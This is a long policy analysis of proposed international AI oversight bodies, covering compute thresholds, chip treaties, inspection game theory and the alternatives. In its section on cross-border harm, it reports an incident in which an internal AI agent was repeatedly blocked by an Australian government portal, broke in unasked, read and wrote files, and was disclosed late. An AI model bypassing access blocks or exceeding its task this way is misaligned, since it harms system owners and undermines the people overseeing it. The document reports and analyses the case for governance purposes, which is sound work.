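With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors might have three months to notice a secret run. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have less than a day, so a treaty with that limit has to stop anyone from assembling an unmonitored data centre. This is why the draft tracks even small numbers of chips.

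Better training methods would put even small clusters beyond control. Today, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the computing needed for the same result fell threefold each year, it would drop to a twenty-seventh in three years, and 16 chips could get the same result in 67 days. To prevent this, the draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, and its technical body would track trends in AI and adjust the thresholds.

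The restriction on research is the most troubling part of the design. A mathematician can improve an algorithm with pencil and paper, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and surveillance of scientists, all of which a government could abuse. But without the restriction, the limits on chips would become less effective as algorithms improved. Anyone who supports a long ban has to accept one of these problems or show that algorithmic progress will slow.

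Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave research alone and lower the limit whenever tests showed that models needed less computing power than before. They would add a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without passing a new law. An international body with the same power could tighten a limit in weeks, but governments would be agreeing in advance to rules they had not seen.

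### Joint laboratories

Several of the treaty proposals would allow the most advanced work to continue in one laboratory under international control. This makes the ban easier for researchers to accept, since they could work there. It also raises the question of which countries would run the laboratory.

Belfield thought that a laboratory shared by the United States and China was neither feasible nor desirable, because each would expect the other to steal its models. He preferred an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, organised somewhat like the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He pointed out that American companies design most AI chips, but that Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making them, which gives these allies bargaining power. He rated the partnership above private or national projects on legitimacy and safety,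 but considered it the least feasible of the three.

He also ranked it as the least likely to provoke rivals, which seems optimistic. China would face one large project combining the resources of nearly every other advanced economy, and it could easily respond by speeding up. MIRI's coalition avoids this problem by including China from the start, but it needs a degree of agreement between the two governments that MIRI concedes does not yet exist.

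### China's organisation

At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became WAICO and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that autumn, and the signing followed in July 2026.

As far as its listed functions show, WAICO would leave the governance of AI developers to each member, and would neither limit the size of training runs nor require anyone to declare a data centre. This section includes it because it competes with the other designs for members. Its 37 members are a respectable start, but its influence will depend on how much money and technology China and the other members actually provide.

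WAICO could still become a source of rules. Its work on technical standards might produce common tests, and members could later agree to report incidents or check each other's results. But the IAEA's Statute provided for inspectors from the start, whereas WAICO's members would still have to agree to have them, and none of the published descriptions of WAICO mention inspectors.

### What would make a country join

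Countries without a frontier laboratory would need a reason to join an oversight agency. The IAEA offered help with reactors, medicine and farming, and Belfield proposed that an AI agency offer training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. He cited a French commission that recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries. The commission also wanted a World AI Organization with binding standards.

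Market access could also be a benefit. Ho and colleagues suggested that countries with advanced AI might one day refuse to supply powerful systems to places with inadequate rules. Help with writing and enforcing adequate rules would then be very valuable, because it would give those places access to better technology.

In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use the reactor peacefully. India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. An agency that rewarded members with AI chips would likewise be handing out the technology it was trying to control. Remote access to computing power would be safer, because the supplier could see who was using it and switch it off. Some governments would like remote access less because that control would leave them dependent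 on foreign data centres.

A reward is also worth little if countries can get it elsewhere. A hospital can download an open model without its government joining anything. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates obtained chips by negotiating with Washington. If WAICO provides training and technology without inspections, an agency that demands inspections will have to offer considerably more. An agency backed by both the United States and China would not have this problem, because together they supply most of the technology other countries want.

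### How OpenAI's proposal changed

OpenAI has called for an international body on and off since 2023, but with different powers each time. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a post of 22 May 2023, Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, check compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

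Under the three founders' proposal, companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. Companies could begin by following some of the rules voluntarily, and national governments could then adopt them. The founders also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. The proposed body is recognisably an oversight agency, with inspectors and a threshold for oversight, but they did not say who would join or what would happen to a country that refused.

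In 2023 Altman recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because an authority that can restrict deployment has nearly the same power as one that approves it.

Sam Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Kalak's *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (2026), he proposed an organisation like the IAEA to coordinate risk assessment and transparency in the development of powerful AI. He also warned of disastrous consequences if one company or country controlled the technology. Risk assessment and transparency are much weaker measures than the inspections and deployment limits proposed in 2023.

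In May 2026 OpenAI backed a body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. These functions do not include inspections or penalties, although the headline called the body a "watchdog". The proposal answered the question of membership, which OpenAI had left open in 2023. It was unclear whether China would accept American leadership, especially as it was about to found an organisation of its own.

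OpenAI may have had stronger powers in mind than the brief news reports mention. Still, by 2026 the label "IAEA for AI" meant something less specific than it had in 2023, and a government that endorsed it could have in mind almost anything from a test laboratory to a licensing authority.

### What the candidates for Secretary-General proposed

On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga to succeed Guterres, told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She said the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons. She wanted governments to start regulating immediately, and the United States and China to cooperate instead of competing.

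Baki's reported remarks do not propose an agency, threshold or inspection system. Nuclear weapons are subject to several different kinds of rule, including a ban for most countries, inspections of civilian material and voluntary limits between the largest powers, so a negotiator could not tell from the comparison alone what to draft. She might have had unusual access to one of the governments that matter most. Anadolu's *Who is Ivonne Baki, the Ecuadorian diplomat with Trump ties* describes her long acquaintance with Trump and her claim that the United States supported her candidacy.

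Olara Otunnu of Uganda proposed a "special body" a day earlier. It would oversee the UN's work on AI and possibly create frameworks for AI's safety and its effects on jobs, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*. The proposal resembles the coordinating office that the UN's AI Advisory Body wanted in 2024 more than it resembles an inspectorate.

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, said at a July debate between candidates for UN secretary-general that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race* reported. He preferred "a collaborative platform" where participants would define rules of behaviour together without stifling innovation. The three designs by researchers are meant to avoid the problem of diffuse development by monitoring governments, chips or very large projects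 instead of every model.

### An undeclared data centre

Suppose satellite pictures show a new data centre in a country that has joined none of these bodies. The cooling equipment suggests a capacity of about 30 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 H100 chips. The government has not announced the data centre and refuses to answer questions about it, but it is breaking no agreement because the country is not a member.

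The most useful facts would be who owns the building, who rents it and where the chips came from. If the tenant were an American cloud company, the US government could demand its records. A chip registry like the one Belfield proposed would list the last registered owner of each batch, and that company would have to explain how the chips got there. But the registry would not include chips sold before it began, or Chinese chips if China stayed out.

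The inspection agency could not enter the site. Members of the chip treaty could refuse to sell the country further advanced chips, but this would hurt it only when its existing chips became obsolete, too late to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the site could finish in about 96 days. The treaty's later stages include a faster remedy. Chips could carry a component that needs regular approval from outside, and they would slow down or stop if the approval did not arrive. This would work only if manufacturers had built in the component and the operator had not found a way around it.

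The certification body would not need to know what was happening inside the facility. The country would have no certificate, so members would already be refusing its AI exports and withholding chips. If the owner hoped to sell AI services abroad, these restrictions could persuade the government to apply for certification and accept the supervision that comes with it. If the customer were the country's own intelligence service, members would have no exports to block.

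**The coalition against superintelligence** would treat the site as an emergency because it could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Members would press the country to join and admit inspectors. If it refused, the draft treaty allows them to escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to destroying the hardware. The UN Charter permits an attack only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, Russia, France or Britain could still veto that authorisation.

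An attack could also hit a harmless data centre by mistake. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it accused of making an ingredient of nerve gas, but its evidence later came under serious doubt. Supporters of the treaty would reply that the threat of force is meant to make countries admit inspectors before anyone uses it. The threat may have that effect on a small country without allies, but it is less likely to work on a nuclear-armed one.

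WAICO could invite the country to join and offer it training. China might have more influence acting on its own if it had supplied the chips or lent the money for the building.

In every case the result would depend heavily on two governments.

| Design | What it would need from the United States | What it would need from China |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency with a chip treaty | A halt to chip sales, even to a friendly country | No sales of Chinese chips to fill the gap |
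| Certification of countries | Closed markets for the country's AI exports | The same |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Intelligence, joint pressure and limits on its own laboratories | The same |
| WAICO | Nothing, since it is not a member | Any pressure on the host |

All three designs would struggle to stop the same data centre if it were in the United States or China. The chip treaty could not cut the United States off from chips that American companies design, and China would already be outside the treaty. A certification body could refuse the United States a certificate, but few members could realistically stop buying American AI. Under MIRI's treaty, a secret American or Chinese data centre would destroy the agreement on which the coalition rests, and neither country could force the other to close it without risking war.

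## The argument for an oversight agency, premise by premise

Each of the researchers' designs needs Washington and Beijing to let outsiders check what their own companies do. The argument for an oversight agency therefore has to show that the world needs one and that these two governments might accept it. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can do grave harm across borders.
2. States acting alone protect too little against that harm.
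3. An agency could detect breaches of agreed rules in time.
4. The states that matter would join and would respond to a breach.
5. The gains would exceed the costs.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, would give only about a 33% chance to all five being true. The case for a more modest institution depends on fewer premises. For example, an office that only passed reports of AI accidents between governments would have no inspectors, so the case for it wouldn't depend on whether inspectors could find a secret training run.

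### Advanced AI can do grave harm across borders

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health research institute, then turned to a government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

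An Australian government health portal repeatedly blocked requests from an OpenAI agent. The agent found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password, and used it to read internal program files, list other files and write a small test file. Nobody had asked it to break in. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

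Australia's government learned of this three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages, released to parliament in November, that show why it took so long.

| Period (Australian time) | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented it but did not tell Australia |
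| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning passed from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It disclosed the breach in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. Australian time to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare first noticed the email a day and a half later. Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and the choice of mailbox.

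The case is good evidence that an AI agent can enter a foreign government's computers without anyone ordering an attack, and that the affected country may depend on the developer to learn of the breach. It was not an isolated case. According to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026), Albanese said there had been dozens of other cases of improper access, and agents had also entered the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

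The incident is poor evidence of grave harm. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, and Albanese later called the direct implications "minor". The portal may also have been an easy target. Soon after the disclosure, Australia told its departments to review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Getting into a neglected statistics server doesn't show that an agent could get into the controls of a power grid.

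Sceptics can therefore accept everything Australia has disclosed and still reject the premise. The best reply is that the damage was limited by what the portal contained, not by anything the agent did. The agent kept looking for a way in after the server had refused it, and its developer did not notice for weeks. The same behaviour on a hospital's network could hurt people. Deliberate attacks add to the danger. Australia's cybersecurity agency says hackers and foreign governments use AI to find weaknesses faster and attack at greater scale. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026), but that total does not show how many of the threats involved AI.

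The premise is well supported if "grave" means serious damage to another country's services. If it means a catastrophe, the evidence is mostly laboratory tests and forecasts like those the UN's Scientific Panel reviewed. Which meaning is used affects what kind of agency the argument can justify. The risk of damage to hospitals is a good reason to require incident reports and outside tests, but few governments would accept a worldwide limit on training for that reason alone.

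### States acting alone protect too little

Australia's response is also the best recent evidence against this premise, because the government did not wait for an international body. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans a regulator that could punish AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027.

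If such a law had been in force last June, Australia would probably have heard from OpenAI in August, about four weeks earlier than it did. It would not have heard in June, because OpenAI had not yet noticed what had happened. The law would be most effective against companies that do business in Australia, since a foreign laboratory with no staff, customers or property there could ignore a fine.

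The laboratory's own government could require it to take safety measures, but has less reason to when some of the benefit goes to people abroad. Suppose a measure costs the laboratory $10 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm at home and $9 million abroad. The world as a whole gains a net $5 million. A government that counts only harm to its own people sees $10 million of costs and $6 million of benefits, so it does not require the measure. Economists call the harm abroad an externality, and externalities are a common reason for treaties on pollution.

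Rivalry between governments makes the problem worse. In a simple example, two countries can each race ahead or show restraint, for instance by requiring outside tests before any very large training run. The numbers in the table measure how well each country does. They are invented and only illustrate the structure of the problem.

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
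| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both governments understand it, neither has a reason to stop first.

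The objection to this model is that even the winner of a race may lose control of its own system. If a country that races alone has a probability *q* of losing control and ending up with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*) instead of 4, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is above a quarter. A government that believed the risk was that high would prefer restraint as long as its rival also held back, so it would not be tempted to cheat.

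The more dangerous the US and Chinese governments think an AI race is, the less they need inspectors to check each other's compliance, provided that each knows the other sees the same danger. They need inspection most when they think the risk is small and the gain from winning is large. Both have behaved more as if the risk were small and the gain large, so the prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model of them for now.

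### Assurance for countries without laboratories

The game leaves out most of the world, since few countries could enter the race. Accascina's argument for an international body is mainly about the countries left out, because they lack the assurance that national testing institutes give Britain and the United States. Accascina compares this with nuclear energy, where countries without a nuclear programme get assurance from a system none of them could have built alone.

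Building a testing institute in every country would be wasteful, and in many places impractical. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Vili Lehdonvirta and two colleagues, which found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, of which just 30 had centres with the graphics chips that AI uses. A government elsewhere could train good testers and still have to send the work to a foreign data centre.

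However, Accascina overstates how exclusive the present arrangement is. Belfield records that by 2024 an international network linked the British and American institutes with bodies from eight other countries and the EU. Australia was one of those countries and now has its own AI Safety Institute. But after the breach, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said that "we have no federal oversight of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). An institute without a right to see models or receive reports gives its government expertise but not much assurance.

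Host countries also have only limited assurance. The United States has both the laboratories and a testing institute, yet OpenAI's agents got into US government websites too. The model in the Medicare case was for internal use, so a test before public release would have come too late or not at all. If a UN body only copied the British and American tests, it would give 191 more countries the same limited assurance, which doesn't cover internal use. The body would need to ask what companies do with models before releasing them.

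### An agency could detect breaches in time

Inspection changes the game because a cheater can no longer count on a head start. Let *p* be the probability that the other country discovers the cheating and answers by racing too. The cheater then gets 1 if this happens and 4 if it does not:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

Keeping the agreement gives 3, so cheating is not worthwhile if 4 − 3*p* is at most 3, which requires *p* to be at least one third. This result is fairly encouraging for supporters of an agency, because a system that misses half of all violations could still deter both countries from cheating.

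However, detection does not remove the danger that both countries race from the start. If A expects B to race, A does better to race as well. Racing immediately gives A 1, while restraint gives it only *p* on average, since it gets 1 if it catches B and joins the race, and 0 if it does not. So the game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Inspectors can protect mutual restraint once it exists, but they cannot bring it about on their own, because each government also has to believe that the other will hold back.

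The same numbers determine how much trust is necessary. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *b*, restraint gives A 3*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*, and racing gives A *b*(4 − 3*p*) + (1 − *b*). Restraint is at least as good as racing when *b* ≥ (1 − *p*) ÷ (2*p*).

| Chance that cheating is caught and answered | What a cheater gets, if the other restrains | Confidence in the other country needed for restraint |
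|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | No level is enough |
| 33⅓% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 6% |

With the minimum one-third chance of detection, A would cooperate only if it were certain of B's good faith, and it would then have little need for inspectors. Better detection lets governments cooperate with less trust. Rivals who deeply distrust each other would want a chance of detection closer to 75% or 90%.

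Inspectors would have to detect cheating more reliably if the prize for winning the race were larger or if detection came later. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to be at least seven ninths, or 78%. People who expect advanced AI to give one country a decisive advantage over all others should therefore demand much better inspection than people who expect a modest lead. If the prize stayed at 4 but inspectors discovered the cheating so late that the cheater still ended up with 2, *p* would have to be at least a half. If the cheater kept 3 or more, even certain detection would not make cheating a losing choice.

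Whether inspectors could reach these levels depends on what they are looking for. Very large training runs are the easiest to detect because of their size. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. It would use tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites would detect such a site, and only a handful of companies could afford it. With access to sites and chip records, an agency could plausibly detect a secret run on that scale far more than a third of the time.

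Belfield expected computing power to keep driving progress. He said his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not, or if developers found much better algorithms or learned to spread training over many sites. Even if he is right, matching an older model takes less computing power each year, so an agency could monitor frontier models very well and still miss a country building a model that matched those of three years earlier.

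Misbehaviour inside a laboratory is much harder to detect. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach and still took up to 54 days to identify it. A visiting inspector who counted chips would have seen nothing unusual, because the agent was doing ordinary work on ordinary hardware. An agency could require companies to monitor their agents and keep logs, and check whether they did. It would then be auditing each company's own ability to detect problems, and the company's employees would usually know about a problem before the inspectors did.

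A sensitive system also risks false alarms. If inspectors have a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false report in ten years is about 40%. If the accused country's rival responds by racing, the mistake destroys an agreement that both countries were keeping. The agency would need time to check a suspicion before publishing it, which conflicts with the need for a quick warning.

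### The states that matter would join and respond

The probability *p* is the chance that someone detects the cheating and the other country acts on it. If inspectors detect 60% of violations and governments respond to half of those, *p* is only 30%, and a country gains more by cheating than by complying. In the nuclear cases, inspectors often reported accurately while governments failed to agree on a response, so the response rate deserves at least as much attention as the detection rate.

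The game gives some grounds for optimism. Once A knows that B is racing, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to restrain itself, so its threat to respond is believable. Nor does the response require a vote in the Security Council. But responding means abandoning the agreement, which brings back the danger the agreement was supposed to prevent. Only countries that can race can respond this way, and Australia did not have that option after the Medicare breach because it could not have built its own frontier laboratory.

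Membership is the bigger obstacle. Accascina acknowledges that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in letting a multilateral body into its laboratories. He replies that rivalry between Washington and Moscow also seemed to rule out nuclear inspections in 1953. The IAEA was founded four years later because both governments had concluded that it was better for each to see what the other was doing.

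The nuclear comparison gives the argument only limited support, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted, did not inspect their own weapons programmes. The precedent suggests that the United States and China might agree to an agency that monitored other countries. Such an agency would miss most of the frontier AI development that needs oversight, because it takes place in those two countries.

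Accascina's practical proposal is much more modest, and so has better prospects. He wants the UN to set up a small evaluation unit as part of its current internal reforms, using resources it already has, such as its International Computing Centre. The unit would invite laboratories to give it the same access they voluntarily give Britain and the United States. He argues that laboratories have their own reasons to agree, because a UN evaluation would be a credential they could show to customers everywhere and could save them from negotiating a different test with every government.

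Relying on companies' consent has two weaknesses. The White House, which has already suspended a leading American model once, could forbid a willing company to give UN testers its model. The companies most worth examining could also refuse.

The great powers may still change their positions to some extent. OpenAI's agents entered American government websites as well as Australian ones, so Washington has been a victim of the same problem. It can use its own law to deal with American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and Beijing is in the reverse position. If the two governments reported serious incidents to each other, each would get something it cannot get alone, while conceding much less than if it admitted inspectors to its data centres. The premise is believable for reciprocal reporting of this kind but, on present evidence, not for an agency with a right of entry.

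### The gains exceed the costs

An agency's budget would be the smallest of its costs. If an agency spent €400 million a year, roughly the IAEA's regular budget, and a serious AI disaster would cost €400 billion, the agency would cover its budget by lowering the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If its rules also delayed useful products worth €10 billion a year, it would have to lower the chance by 2.6 percentage points. These figures are made up, but they show why the argument is mostly about the effects of an agency's rules and powers.

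Regulators risk being captured by the companies they oversee. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI companies would have unusual opportunities to do this because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Inspectors might come from these companies and hope to return to them. Large developers could also support expensive rules that keep smaller competitors out.

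Belfield's answer is to regulate only training runs above a high threshold. He expected this to affect between five and ten of the biggest companies in the world, for which the paperwork would be a small part of the cost of a run. This protects universities and small firms but not the agency itself, since ten rich companies with a common interest can coordinate their lobbying far more easily than a thousand small ones. Public test methods and a waiting period before inspectors may work for a developer would better protect the agency from that influence.

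A great power has captured other inspection bodies before. In April 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, pushed the organisation's members to dismiss its director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. They voted to remove him by 48 votes to 7. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then he had a successor. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials would have both cases in mind if someone proposed sending international inspectors into Chinese data centres.

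An agency would also concentrate power and secrets in one place. Belfield cites RAND's scale of five security levels for AI developers. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. If an agency collected copies of frontier models for testing, spies would have one more place to steal them from, and its staff would include nationals of many countries. The agency could avoid this by testing models on the developers' premises. The risk of concentrated power is greater with proposals that give one international laboratory the sole right to do advanced work, because whoever controlled that laboratory would have no competitor to check them.

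The choice of threshold can shift the problems caused by outdated rules but can't remove them. According to Belfield, governments intend to raise the threshold for extra scrutiny over time, so that it always covers only a few systems at the frontier. That keeps the burden low but releases older dangerous models from oversight. Lowering the threshold instead, as supporters of a strict treaty propose, shifts the burden to a growing number of companies. Gomes points to another gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification is significant, and removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to qualify.

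The last major drawback is restricted access, which Gomes expects to push people towards tools that nobody supervises. Part of his evidence is a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence that office workers ignore bans on chatbots, but it offers little evidence about whether governments or weapons makers could evade an international agency.

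Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In October 2026, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language, and Australian officials took several government websites offline to repair them. An agency that barred the public from using models capable of hacking might have barred these researchers too.

Gomes distinguishes restriction alone from restriction combined with subsidised access through monitored data centres. He thinks the second would keep more users where someone can audit them, though determined evaders would still leave. The subsidised alternative is a useful condition for any agency that limits access, but somebody has to pay for the subsidies.

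Most of these drawbacks grow with an agency's powers. A body that receives incident reports and publishes test results restricts nobody, holds few secrets and is hardly worth capturing. One that licenses training runs has all of the problems above. The premise is therefore easy to defend for a modest body, but for a powerful one it depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People who disagree about that likelihood will also disagree about the drawbacks.

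### Alternatives to an agency

Even if all five premises hold, an agency could still be the wrong choice if a cheaper arrangement did the same job. The main alternatives are a stronger network of national institutes, an agreement between the United States and China, and several overlapping bodies with different tasks.

| | What it could do about a case like Medicare | What it could do about a secret training run | Main weakness |
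|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | Pass on a warning, if the host's institute has one | Little, unless national law lets institutes inspect | No duty on companies or members |
| US–China agreement | Nothing for a third country, unless the two agree to inform others | Let each rival check the other | Depends on relations between two governments |
| Several overlapping bodies | Require a report, under national law | Combine satellite images, chip records and intelligence | Nobody is responsible for the whole |
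| Oversight agency | Receive the report and inform every country affected | Send inspectors, if the host admits them | The most important states may stay out |

The great advantage of the network of institutes is that it already exists. Its members have testers and contacts with the companies, and without a treaty they could agree to use common tests and to inform an affected country within, say, three days of learning about an incident. But institutes can only pass on what they know, so countries would also need laws that make companies report incidents. Australia is writing a law that would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue and to open their models to evaluation, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. If the main host countries did the same, the network would address most of what went wrong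 in the Medicare case.

The network of institutes would do less about a race. Institutes work for their own governments, and a government that had decided to race would be very unlikely to let its institute tell a rival. Belfield did not list China among the members, although China had said it would set up its own institute.

An agreement between the United States and China fits the game better than any other option, because the two countries dominate AI computing power. They could inspect each other on equal terms without involving 190 other governments, and would need no international staff with access to both sides' secrets. If the aim is only to stop the two leaders from racing, this is probably the most realistic route. But a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could end the agreement. Other countries would also have to accept the two governments' word that all was well, and the two might tolerate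 a risk that fell mainly on others, as in the example of the $10 million safety measure.

States now have overlapping bodies, which leave room to experiment and can combine different kinds of evidence. If three independent sources each had a 30% chance of detecting a secret training run, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 66%, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34. The true figure would be lower because the sources would overlap in practice, and an operator who hid a building from satellites would probably also try to hide its chip purchases. Companies would also face many different tests, and Accascina thinks this fragmentation would make them welcome a UN unit.

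None of the alternatives provides findings that countries outside the leading two can trust and have a right to receive. This gap is the strongest remaining reason for an international body, and it concerns information more than control. A body with a duty to collect incident reports and share them with the countries affected could grow out of the network of institutes.

The disagreement is then about when to start. Belfield thought that building these institutions might take years or decades, and that each step would create pressure for the next. But Accascina argues that private deals between laboratories and their host governments are setting the pattern now, and that officials will find it easier to extend those deals than to replace them. The Medicare case gives his argument some support, because Australia, a close American ally and a member of the network, still found out through a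 public mailbox.
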